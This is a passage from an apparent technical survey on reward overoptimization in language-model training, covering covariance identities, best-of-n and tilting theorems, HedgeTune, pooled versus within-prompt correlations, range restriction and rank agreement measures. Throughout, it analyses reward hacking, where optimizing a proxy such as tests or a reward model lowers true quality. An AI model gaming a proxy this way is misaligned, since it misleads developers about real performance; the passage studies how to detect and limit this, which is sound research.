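The base-policy theorems give different bounds for such a step. A small tilted step goes entirely in the proxy's direction, so its proxy gain g equals √χ² to first order. The penalty in Liu and colleagues' sharper bound depends on χ² − g², so it drops out and leaves r · √χ², which is the true change. At r = 0.73, Theorem 5.1 guarantees only 0.43 · √χ², a little over half of the actual gain. Both theorems require r > 0, so neither covers a step from a policy on which the correlation has turned negative.

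Some methods satisfy Δ = r · √χ² exactly, even for large steps. One is to keep only the answers that pass a test and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if the model imitates those answers perfectly, the relative gain in its pass rate equals the chi-squared divergence of the step. If the true reward T differs from the test result P, the same calculation gives a gain in T of Cov(P, T)/E[P], which is r · √χ² in standard deviations of T.

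Suppose half of a model's patches pass the tests, half of the passing patches deserve merging, and none of the failing ones do. The correlation between passing and deserving merging is 0.58. Keeping only the passing patches, a change with √χ² = 1, raises the share of mergeable patches from 25% to 50%, an increase of 0.58 standard deviations. Every patch then passes, so the tests cannot improve the model further.

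### How many peaks the true reward can have

The identity locates the peaks of the true reward but doesn't limit their number. Khalaf and colleagues' Theorem 1 does, for any family of policies indexed by one parameter θ, such as the tilting strength or the n in best-of-n selection. The theorem requires that raising θ always makes a higher-scoring answer more likely relative to a lower-scoring one, and that the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with θ is continuous and strictly increasing in the answer's score. They conclude that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the mean true reward either moves in one direction as θ rises or has exactly one turning point.

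That leaves four possible shapes:

- The true reward keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking. (Their definition starts at the peak, so it corresponds to overoptimization and not to a drop below the base policy.)
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 30th and 70th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 5%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n selection meets both of the theorem's conditions, yet the mean true reward changes direction twice, going from 0.45 for n = 1 to 0.50 for n = 2, 0.38 for n = 6 and 0.64 for n = 20. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with θ. For tilting and best-of-n selection, the conclusion holds if the average true reward at each proxy score changes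 direction at most once as the score increases. The three-answer example satisfies this condition, since the true reward goes from 0 to 1 and then to −1. A proxy would violate it if bad answers that exploit the proxy scored above ordinary good answers but below excellent ones.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the usual rise and fall of the true reward with a formula. The proxy reward x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹² · (1 − x), which peaks at the 92nd percentile of the proxy. The mean true reward of best-of-n selection is then proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)). On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, a single sample from the base policy averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13. Here again there is a long decline before the policy becomes worse than the base policy, which happens only when n exceeds 156.

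### Zero covariance at the peak, and HedgeTune

Theorem 3 in the same paper gives the condition for the peak under three selection methods. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates from the base policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(s · P). This tilts the policy within each pool of candidates, so the covariance identity applies to each pool. The main text gives the condition as zero covariance over the selected outputs, but the appendix derives the more precise condition that the average of the covariances within the pools is zero. The covariance over all selected outputs also includes differences between pools, so it can be somewhat above or below zero at the peak. With large pools the two conditions agree, because soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy.

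For ordinary best-of-n, the condition for a peak is zero covariance between the true reward and the logarithm of the proxy's percentile. This follows from the same identity, because the winner's percentile u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is a uniform distribution tilted by log u with strength n − 1. A correlation computed from raw scores may therefore be small but non-zero at the exact peak.

The third method, *best-of-Poisson*, draws the number of candidates at random before picking the best. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same mean proxy reward by at most 0.007 nats. It uses little compute to produce outputs close to those of a tilted policy, without training one.

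Khalaf and colleagues turn these conditions into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It starts from base-policy outputs that have both a proxy score and a gold label, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For each candidate value of the parameter, it reweights the labelled outputs as the selection method would and estimates the derivative of the mean true reward. It then searches for the value at which the estimate is zero. Because all the labels come from the base policy, the same labelled set can be used for every value of the parameter.

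They first tested it with a fault they had planted. A Pythia model with about 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy was identical to the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order, varying the reversed share from the top 5% to the top 20%. With best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best strength gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

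The second experiment used proxies whose faults came from training. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger gold reward model. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels. They applied the selection methods to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where overoptimization appeared, tuning n or the strength stopped selection at the peak of the gold reward. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold reward from the start, the best strength was zero. In their conference slides, they add that the method also worked on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

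These experiments support the theory more than they show that the method is practical. The 800 prompts had about ten million answers, which a gold reward model can score but people cannot. According to the slides, a small calibration set is enough. HedgeTune also has the weakness in Theorem 1. In the counterexample with two turns, a search for a zero derivative could stop at the minor peak near n = 2 or at the trough near n = 6. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a single peak and that simple estimates become numerically unstable.

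*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the idea to several scores at once, including the log-probabilities of different language models. The method gives each score a weight and tunes the weights on a small number of prompts with gold-labelled candidates. The derivative with respect to a weight is the covariance of the gold reward with that score, averaged over the pools. Without the optional penalty on large weights, each weight therefore stops changing when its covariance is zero. Weights can also be negative. If a proxy already has negative covariance with the true reward under the base policy, tilting away from it improves the outputs.

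### Natural gradients follow the path exactly

The covariance identity carries over exactly to only some of the gradient methods that can train a language model. *Natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, while ordinary gradient ascent measures it by how much it changes the weights. If every answer has its own parameter, natural gradient multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a formula in which the policy after k steps is the starting policy times the exponential of the sum, over all steps, of step size times reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With a fixed proxy reward for complete answers, this is the tilted policy whose strength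 is the sum of the step sizes. In evolutionary game theory the same rule is called the replicator equation, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the connection to design a learning algorithm.

Natural gradient still follows this path under a KL penalty, but it moves more slowly and stops at tilt strength 1/β. This is because the penalty term on a tilted policy is proportional to the proxy reward, apart from a constant.

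GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training on automatically checked tasks, changes the speed in another way. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides their advantages by the group's standard deviation. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the exact tilt for natural gradient and describes how GRPO departs from it when answers either pass or fail. The departure depends on the standard deviation and on the probability that a group contains both passes and failures, since a group with identical results gives no learning signal. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight contain both.

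For a single prompt, both factors are the same for every answer, so they don't change the path. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the proxy leaves r · sd(T), so the correlation sets the rate more directly than it does under plain tilting. Across many prompts, the factors differ, so GRPO weights the within-prompt covariances unequally, and their plain average can have the opposite sign from the change in true reward at the next step.

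### Ordinary gradients

Ordinary gradient ascent moves the weights along the gradient of the mean proxy reward. The mean true reward then changes at a rate equal to the inner product of this gradient and the gradient of the mean true reward. This inner product replaces the covariance. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that even in a very simple model, ordinary gradient ascent resembles the replicator equation but does not quite match it.

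Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out how each answer's logit (the number that sets its probability before rescaling) changes during ordinary gradient training. If the answers share nothing, an answer's logit changes at the rate π(y) · A(y), where natural gradient would give A(y). The inner product then becomes

Σ π(y)² · ( P(y) − E_π[P] ) · ( T(y) − E_π[T] )

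The covariance has the same form as the sum above, but with π(y) in place of π(y)², so rare answers have even less influence on an ordinary gradient step than on the covariance. The sum and the covariance can therefore differ in sign. In the three-answer example, the tilted policy of strength 1 has a correlation of −0.32, but the sum is +0.01. One more small natural gradient step would lower the true reward, while an ordinary gradient step would raise it slightly, because answer C is still too rare to gain much.

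A real network shares its weights between all answers, so every answer z also contributes to the logit of y. In Shang and colleagues' formula, this contribution is proportional to π(z) · A(z) and to the similarity of the network's internal features for the two answers. Rewarding answer B could therefore make C more likely even if the policy has never produced C. The covariance over sampled outputs does not capture this effect. Their analysis assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and fixed features, so it shows how the sign can differ but not how often it does for large language models.

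Like the base correlation, any measure computed on samples from the current policy misses outputs that the policy never produces. In practice, it also misses outputs that the policy could produce but that are missing from the labelled sample. In the three-answer example, a sample of 100 outputs from the base policy has a 37% chance of containing no C. The proxy then looks perfect, with an estimated correlation of exactly 1.

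Missing rare outputs barely affects a forecast of the next training step, because they contribute little to that step. Shang and colleagues prove a similar result for longer training. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of outputs that is improbable enough at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy up to a fixed time. But the highest initial probability that set can have shrinks exponentially with that time. If feature vectors have length at most 1, it falls by a factor of about 22,000 for each additional unit of training time.

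### What one checkpoint cannot predict

The identity gives a slope at only one point. Suppose that in the three-answer example the base policy gives C one time in a million and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The on-policy correlation is then 0.99 at strength 2, 0.87 at strength 3, zero at strength 3.9 and −0.92 at strength 5. A developer who measured it at strength 2 would see no sign of the reversal. The size of the negative correlation also doesn't show how much true reward has been lost. At strength 5, the mean true reward has fallen only from its peak of 0.97 to 0.91.

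Measuring how fast the covariance changes is of limited help in predicting where the mean true reward will peak. The covariance changes at the rate E_s[ (P − E_s[P])² · (T − E_s[T]) ], which can be estimated from the same labelled outputs. Under the original base policy, where C's share is one in a hundred, this rate is −0.097. Extrapolating linearly from the initial covariance of 0.21 gives a peak at a strength of about 2.2. The actual peak is at 0.74, and by 2.2 the mean true reward is already below −0.2. The decline accelerates because C's share grows faster the larger it is.

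A low correlation can also be a poor guide to later training. Shang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training can stall arbitrarily long around mediocre answers that are more common than the best ones. A proxy that scores those mediocre answers too low disagrees with the true reward on outputs the policy often produces, but it can keep training from stalling there and raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward would.

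## Which outputs are compared: prompts, checkpoints and narrowing spread

The covariance between proxy and true reward that governs the next training step is computed within each prompt, then averaged across prompts. Many published correlations between the two rewards measure something else. Researchers use "correlation between proxy and true reward" for at least four quantities, which differ in what counts as one data point.

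| One data point | Question the correlation answers |
|---|---|
| An output, with the outputs to all prompts taken together (pooled correlation) | Across the whole dataset, do high-scoring outputs tend to be good ones? |
| An output, measured against other outputs to the same prompt (within-prompt correlation) | Among the answers to one prompt, do the better ones score higher? |
| A checkpoint of one training run | Have the mean proxy reward and the mean true reward risen together so far? |
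| A reward model | Which reward models lead to better trained policies? |

### Easy prompts can produce a correlation on their own

Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are easy and half are hard. Answers to an easy prompt get a proxy reward of 4 or 6 and a true reward of 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. Answers to a hard prompt get 0 or 2 on each, again with all four combinations equally likely. For any one prompt, the proxy reward carries no information about the true reward, so the within-prompt correlation is zero. But the pooled correlation is 0.8, because both rewards are higher for easy prompts than for hard ones.

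The law of total covariance separates the two effects. With x for the prompt,

Cov(P, T) = E_x[ Cov(P, T | x) ] + Cov_x( E[P | x], E[T | x] )

The first term is the average covariance of the two rewards within a prompt, and the second is the covariance of their per-prompt averages across prompts. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 4. Each reward has a variance of 5, so the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

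Only the first term can affect the policy, because training does not choose its prompts. The program compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the advantages. If training on the example teaches the policy to always give the answer with the higher proxy reward, the mean proxy reward rises from 3 to 4, but the mean true reward stays at 3. Suppose instead that the proxy ranked every pair of answers to the same prompt wrongly, so that, for example, an answer with a proxy reward of 6 always had a true reward of 4. Even then, the pooled correlation would be 0.6, and the same training would lower the mean true reward from 3 to 2.

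Training a reward model on pairwise choices does not push these constants toward their correct values. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices. Two reward models can therefore have the same effect in training but very different pooled correlations.

How far the pooled and within-prompt correlations differ depends on the share of each reward's variance that lies between prompts. If these shares are b_P and b_T, then

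ρ_pooled = √(b_P · b_T) · ρ_between + √((1 − b_P) · (1 − b_T)) · ρ_within

where ρ_between is the correlation between the prompts' average rewards.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured all these quantities with GPT-5 as the judge. It scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The judge's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels that came with the data, and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Picking the answer with the highest judge score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given.

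Those answers came from several models and system prompts, whereas in training all the answers come from one policy. A small pilot by Landesberg is closer to training. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and picking the answer with the highest score achieved 2% of the possible improvement. These figures are rough because there were only 24 prompts, but a developer who had computed only the pooled correlation would have expected a much larger improvement.

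The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation is smaller where prompts differ less. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, and the pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation 0.30. Pooled correlation can still be useful for comparing judges. Landesberg tested five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts, and the pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all of them. Ranking the judges by pooled correlation gave the same order as ranking them by the improvement they achieved, while ranking them by within-prompt correlation swapped two of them.

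Pooling can also make a proxy look worse than it is. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for human ratings of the same answers. When b_T is zero, the first term of the formula vanishes, and the pooled correlation is 0.81 to 0.60 times the within-prompt correlation.

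The between-prompt part does matter when developers choose data across prompts, for example by keeping the top-scoring 30% of all answers for fine-tuning. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings differ between prompts. Selecting by raw score gave a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. However, in a preliminary comparison, they detected no difference between models fine-tuned on the two selections.

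### The base-policy bound without prompt differences

The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues uses the pooled correlation, but it also holds for the within-prompt correlation. To see this, subtract any function of the prompt from each reward:

P′(x, y) = P(x, y) − f(x)  and  T′(x, y) = T(x, y) − h(x)

The base policy and the trained policy answer the same prompts, so f(x) and h(x) each have the same average under both policies. Training therefore raises the mean of P′ by as much as the mean of P, and the mean of T′ by as much as the mean of T. The chi-squared divergence depends only on the policies' probabilities, so it is the same whichever rewards are used. P′ and T′ are also reward functions, so Theorem 5.1 applies to them with the correlation and standard deviations recomputed, provided the new correlation is positive.

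The natural choice for f and h is each prompt's average reward under the base policy, which makes r the within-prompt correlation. For the sharper bound, no other choice gives a better guarantee, because the worst-case true reward after subtracting these averages is still possible under any other choice.

The improvement can be large. In the two-prompt construction from Lemma A.3, the guarantee for the policy that always gives the good answer rises from −0.60 to 0.82, which equals the actual change.

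Without the subtraction, variation between prompts limits what either theorem can guarantee. All of the proxy gain g comes from score differences within prompts, so g² is at most (1 − b_P) · χ². Both bounds are positive only when r² > 1 − g²/χ², which requires r² > b_P. With the between-prompt shares that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured on HelpSteer2, the pooled correlation would have to exceed 0.58 for the lowest share and 0.80 for the highest before either theorem could give a guarantee for any policy. In the example with easy and hard prompts, it would have to exceed 0.89, so neither theorem gives a guarantee at the misleading correlation of 0.8.

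### Correlations across checkpoints and across reward models

A correlation across checkpoints describes only the run so far, and the two rewards can diverge later. In one run reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating by the reward model used in training rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a separate gold model fell from 803 to 502.

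Because the mean proxy reward rises almost throughout training, a correlation across checkpoints mostly shows whether the true reward has trended upwards, and it is slow to drop when the true reward starts to fall. In the three-answer example, the correlation across the tilted policies of strength 0, 0.5 and 0.74 is 0.97, although the true reward peaks at strength 0.74 and falls at higher strengths.

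*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation over outputs separately at two checkpoints for agents in control tasks. It used 30 rollouts from a checkpoint in the first 1% of training and 30 from the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but still high, even though reward hacking had occurred. If the rollouts started under different conditions, pooling them may partly explain the high correlation, because a favourable start can raise both rewards, just as an easy prompt does.

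*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) correlates the accuracy of reward models on a test set with the regret of the policies optimized against them. A strong correlation would mean that the test is a good guide for choosing a reward model, but it would not show how well any particular reward model tracks the true reward. One test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses whole language models as data points, checking whether a reward model ranks 20 of them in the same order as human voters do. Errors on single answers can average out in such a ranking, so a reward model could do well on it and still be a poor guide to which of two answers is better.

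### Range restriction

Even the right correlation, measured within prompts on the current policy's outputs, can fall when the relation between the rewards has not changed. If training leaves only answers with similar proxy scores, the remaining differences in true reward come mostly from whatever the proxy does not capture. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. It also affects studies of admission tests, because only admitted applicants go on to get grades. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to a university that admits the top 20% on the sum of a test score and school grades. The test correlated 0.57 with later success among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. A small part of the drop arises because admitted applicants with poor school grades must have high test scores. Removing that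 effect gives 0.40, and range restriction accounts for the rest of the drop.

The classical correction assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the proxy reward plus a residual, T = a + k · P + e, and that the variance v of the residual is the same at every proxy score. For a policy whose proxy scores have standard deviation σ, the covariance is k · σ² and the variance of the true reward is k² · σ² + v, so

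ρ = k · σ / √(k² · σ² + v)

If σ changes to u · σ while k and v stay the same, a correlation of r becomes

r_new = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives Thorndike's formula, which is the same relation solved for the unrestricted correlation. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread of proxy scores halves, and to 0.32 when the spread falls to a quarter of its original value.

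A fall in correlation can be harmless, as best-of-n selection shows. Suppose the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and we keep the sample with the highest proxy reward from each batch of 1,000. The standard deviation of proxy reward among the selected samples is 0.35 times the original, which lowers the correlation among them to 0.42. Their mean true reward is still 2.6 standard deviations above the original mean, as the original correlation implies.

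Conversely, widening the spread of outputs raises the correlation. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer per prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 with the same judge. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) suggests range restriction as an explanation for why a language-model judge's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.81 on one model's outputs but only 0.50 on another's, where the outputs differed less. Each of these two correlations comes from just 30 items, so chance may also have contributed.

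Policies become less varied during training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of responses, a measure of their diversity, fell continuously. But the spread of proxy scores doesn't necessarily shrink as well. Tilting a normal distribution of scores moves its mean but not its spread, and in the three-answer example the spread doubles from the base policy to the optimized policy. Developers therefore need to measure the spread.

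The formula's accuracy also depends on how the policy has changed. Tilting and best-of-n selection change an answer's probability only through its proxy score, so the distribution of true reward stays the same among answers to one prompt with a given score. If the two assumptions hold over the base policy's whole range of scores, they also hold for the new policy. Training may also make a neural network more likely to produce answers with features that the score does not reflect, which is like admitting students partly on other criteria. In simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues with 10% of applicants admitted, estimates from the formula for direct selection were too low by 0.14 on average, while those from a formula that allows for other criteria were too low by 0.02. Pass/fail gold labels, such as whether a maintainer would merge a patch, cause a different problem, because their variance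 depends on the pass rate, which changes with the proxy score. Pfaffel and colleagues found that filling in the missing outcomes from a fitted model recovers the correlation more accurately for pass/fail outcomes.

Range restriction can't change the sign of a correlation, since u is always positive. If the correlation changes from positive to negative by more than sampling error can explain, the relation between the rewards is different on the outputs the policy now produces. A change of sign is therefore stronger evidence of trouble than a fall in the correlation. In the three-answer example, the doubled spread would raise the correlation from 0.73 to 0.91 if the relation were linear, but the actual correlation is −0.85.

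Other statistics can distinguish the two explanations for a fall. The table starts from a policy whose proxy and true rewards both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Situation | Spread of proxy | Spread of true reward | Slope | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Proxy spread halves, same relation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
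| Proxy spread quarters, same relation | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Same spreads, weaker relation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Two of the rows have a correlation of 0.55, but an extra point of proxy reward still comes with 0.8 extra points of true reward in one and only 0.55 in the other. Developers should therefore report the slope, the covariance and both standard deviations beside the correlation. They should compute all of them within prompts and in fixed units, because rescaling the scores at every checkpoint would hide the narrowing spread.

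### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A narrow spread of proxy scores also slows training itself. In the table, halving the spread cuts the covariance to a quarter, and with it the rate at which the true reward rises along the tilted path. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for ordinary gradient training. They define *reward variance* as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to one prompt. Their Theorem 1 says that the time until the mean reward on any given prompt has risen by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

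(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof starts from an earlier finding that the gradient becomes very small when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Their analysis assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

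*Accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, does not affect this limit. A reward model can rank every answer correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. When every answer has its own parameter, training with such a model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly (Theorem 2). The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer far above all the others.

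In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used ArmoRM, a larger reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on preference pairs. The share of prompts whose pairs were generated by the initial policy varied across these proxies, from 0% to 100%. A sixth proxy kept the gold reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances.

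| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

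Razin and colleagues also correlated properties of the reward models with the increase in gold reward after one epoch. The correlation was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the initial policy's outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately made perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative values don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

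Multiplying all scores by a constant raises the reward variance but does not solve the problem, because the gradient estimated from samples is noisy and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on gradients directly. It sorted training prompts into six groups by the variance of rewards within each prompt. The task reward's contribution to the gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the contribution from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six. Those terms therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts. Training only on the highest-variance prompts improved performance across planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding tasks.

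Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3 and test it with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama models. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed across language models. RM-Gemma-2B, one of the four, had the highest reward variance for every initial policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce a matching increase in gold reward.

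## Linear, rank and pairwise measures of agreement

Accuracy depends only on how a proxy ranks answers, while Pearson correlation also depends on how far apart their scores are. A proxy can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Which measure matters depends on whether developers use only the order of the scores or also their size.

### The coefficients

Suppose a model gives five answers to one prompt. The true reward ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the proxy ranks the same answers 1, 3, 2, 5, 4.

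*Spearman's coefficient* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, here 0.8. *Kendall's tau* works on pairs. A pair is concordant if both rewards put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Eight of the ten pairs are concordant and two are discordant, so tau is 0.6. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of concordant pairs, here 80%. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one.

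Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed a measure called xi. To compute it, sort the n answers by proxy reward and write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for their ranks by true reward. Then, if there are no ties,

ξ = 1 − 3 · Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

If the proxy is informative, neighbours in the sorted list have similar true rewards and the sum is small. In large samples, xi approaches 0 when the two rewards are independent and 1 when the true reward is any function of the proxy, including a decreasing one. *The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations* (2025) notes that xi is 1 for a variable paired with either itself or its negative, while Spearman's coefficient is +1 and −1 respectively.

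Xi needs care in small samples because its maximum is (n − 2)/(n + 1), which is well below 1 when n is small. For five answers the maximum is 0.5, and both a perfect ranking and a perfectly reversed one reach it. The five answers above give 0.125. Tests of dependence based on xi are also less sensitive than tests based on three older rank measures, as Shi, Drton and Han (2020) prove in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*.

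If the two rewards are jointly normal with Pearson correlation ρ, pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, Kendall's tau is (2/π) · arcsin(ρ), and Spearman's coefficient is (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

| Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Accuracy | Xi (large samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.70 |

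A tau of 0.59 and a Pearson correlation of 0.80 can therefore describe equally good proxies. Without joint normality, the conversions can fail completely.

### Ties and pass/fail labels

Test suites pass or fail a patch, and many gold labels have only two values, so real data contain many ties. Kendall's tau-b, the usual version of the coefficient for such data, divides the difference between the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs by √(pairs the proxy does not tie · pairs the true reward does not tie). *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to evaluate machine translation metrics, shows that the existing versions of tau, including tau-b, give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. In its example, one metric gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong, counting ties, but these versions score the two about equally or score the worse one higher.

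Ties can also inflate an average of within-prompt correlations. If all answers to a prompt get the same score, the correlation for that prompt is undefined and the prompt drops out of the average. *Ties Matter* found that rounding one metric's scores into buckets greatly raised its average correlation, but the average then covered fewer groups of translations.

The convention for ties greatly affects accuracy in the earlier example, where half of the patches pass the tests and half of those, but no others, deserve merging. Among pairs with one mergeable and one unmergeable patch, the tests order two-thirds correctly and tie the rest. Accuracy is therefore 67% if ties count as errors, 83% if they count as half correct, and 100% if they are left out. Pearson, Spearman and tau-b are all 0.58 here, because they coincide when both rewards have two values.

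Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define the *pairwise error* as the expected penalty on two answers drawn from the base policy: 1 if the proxy and true rewards order them oppositely, and 1/2 if only one of the rewards ties them. For the patches, this error is 0.19.

A two-valued gold label also limits the coefficients when the proxy has a continuous score. For example, a proxy with normally distributed scores can place every good answer above every bad one and still have coefficients below 1.

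| Share of good answers | Pearson | Spearman | Tau-b | Accuracy on good–bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 100% |

The proxy is perfect in both rows. If the share of good answers changes during training, the three correlations change with it, so accuracy on good–bad pairs (the area under the ROC curve) is easier to compare between checkpoints. The covariance still determines the next training step. For a 0/1 label with a share q of good answers, the covariance equals q · (1 − q) times the difference between the mean proxy rewards of good and bad answers.

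A proxy can also fail by giving different scores to answers that deserve the same one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests this with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

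### Order and size

The table gives each measure for the three-answer example. Accuracy and tau-b use pairs of answers drawn independently from the policy, and accuracy leaves out pairs in which both answers are the same. In the last column, the proxy reward of the harmful answer C is 30 instead of 3.

| Measure | Base policy | Optimized policy | Base policy, C scored 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.73 | −0.85 | −0.12 |
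| Spearman | 0.92 | −0.82 | 0.92 |
| Tau-b | 0.92 | −0.69 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 15% | 96% |
| Xi | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy misranks every pair that contains C, but these make up only 4% of the untied pairs under the base policy. If C appeared once in a thousand outputs instead of once in a hundred, accuracy would be 99.6%. A rank measure can therefore be nearly perfect on base-policy outputs even when the proxy misranks the answer that optimization will find. Xi does not reveal the problem even under the optimized policy, because the true reward is always a function of the proxy reward in this example.

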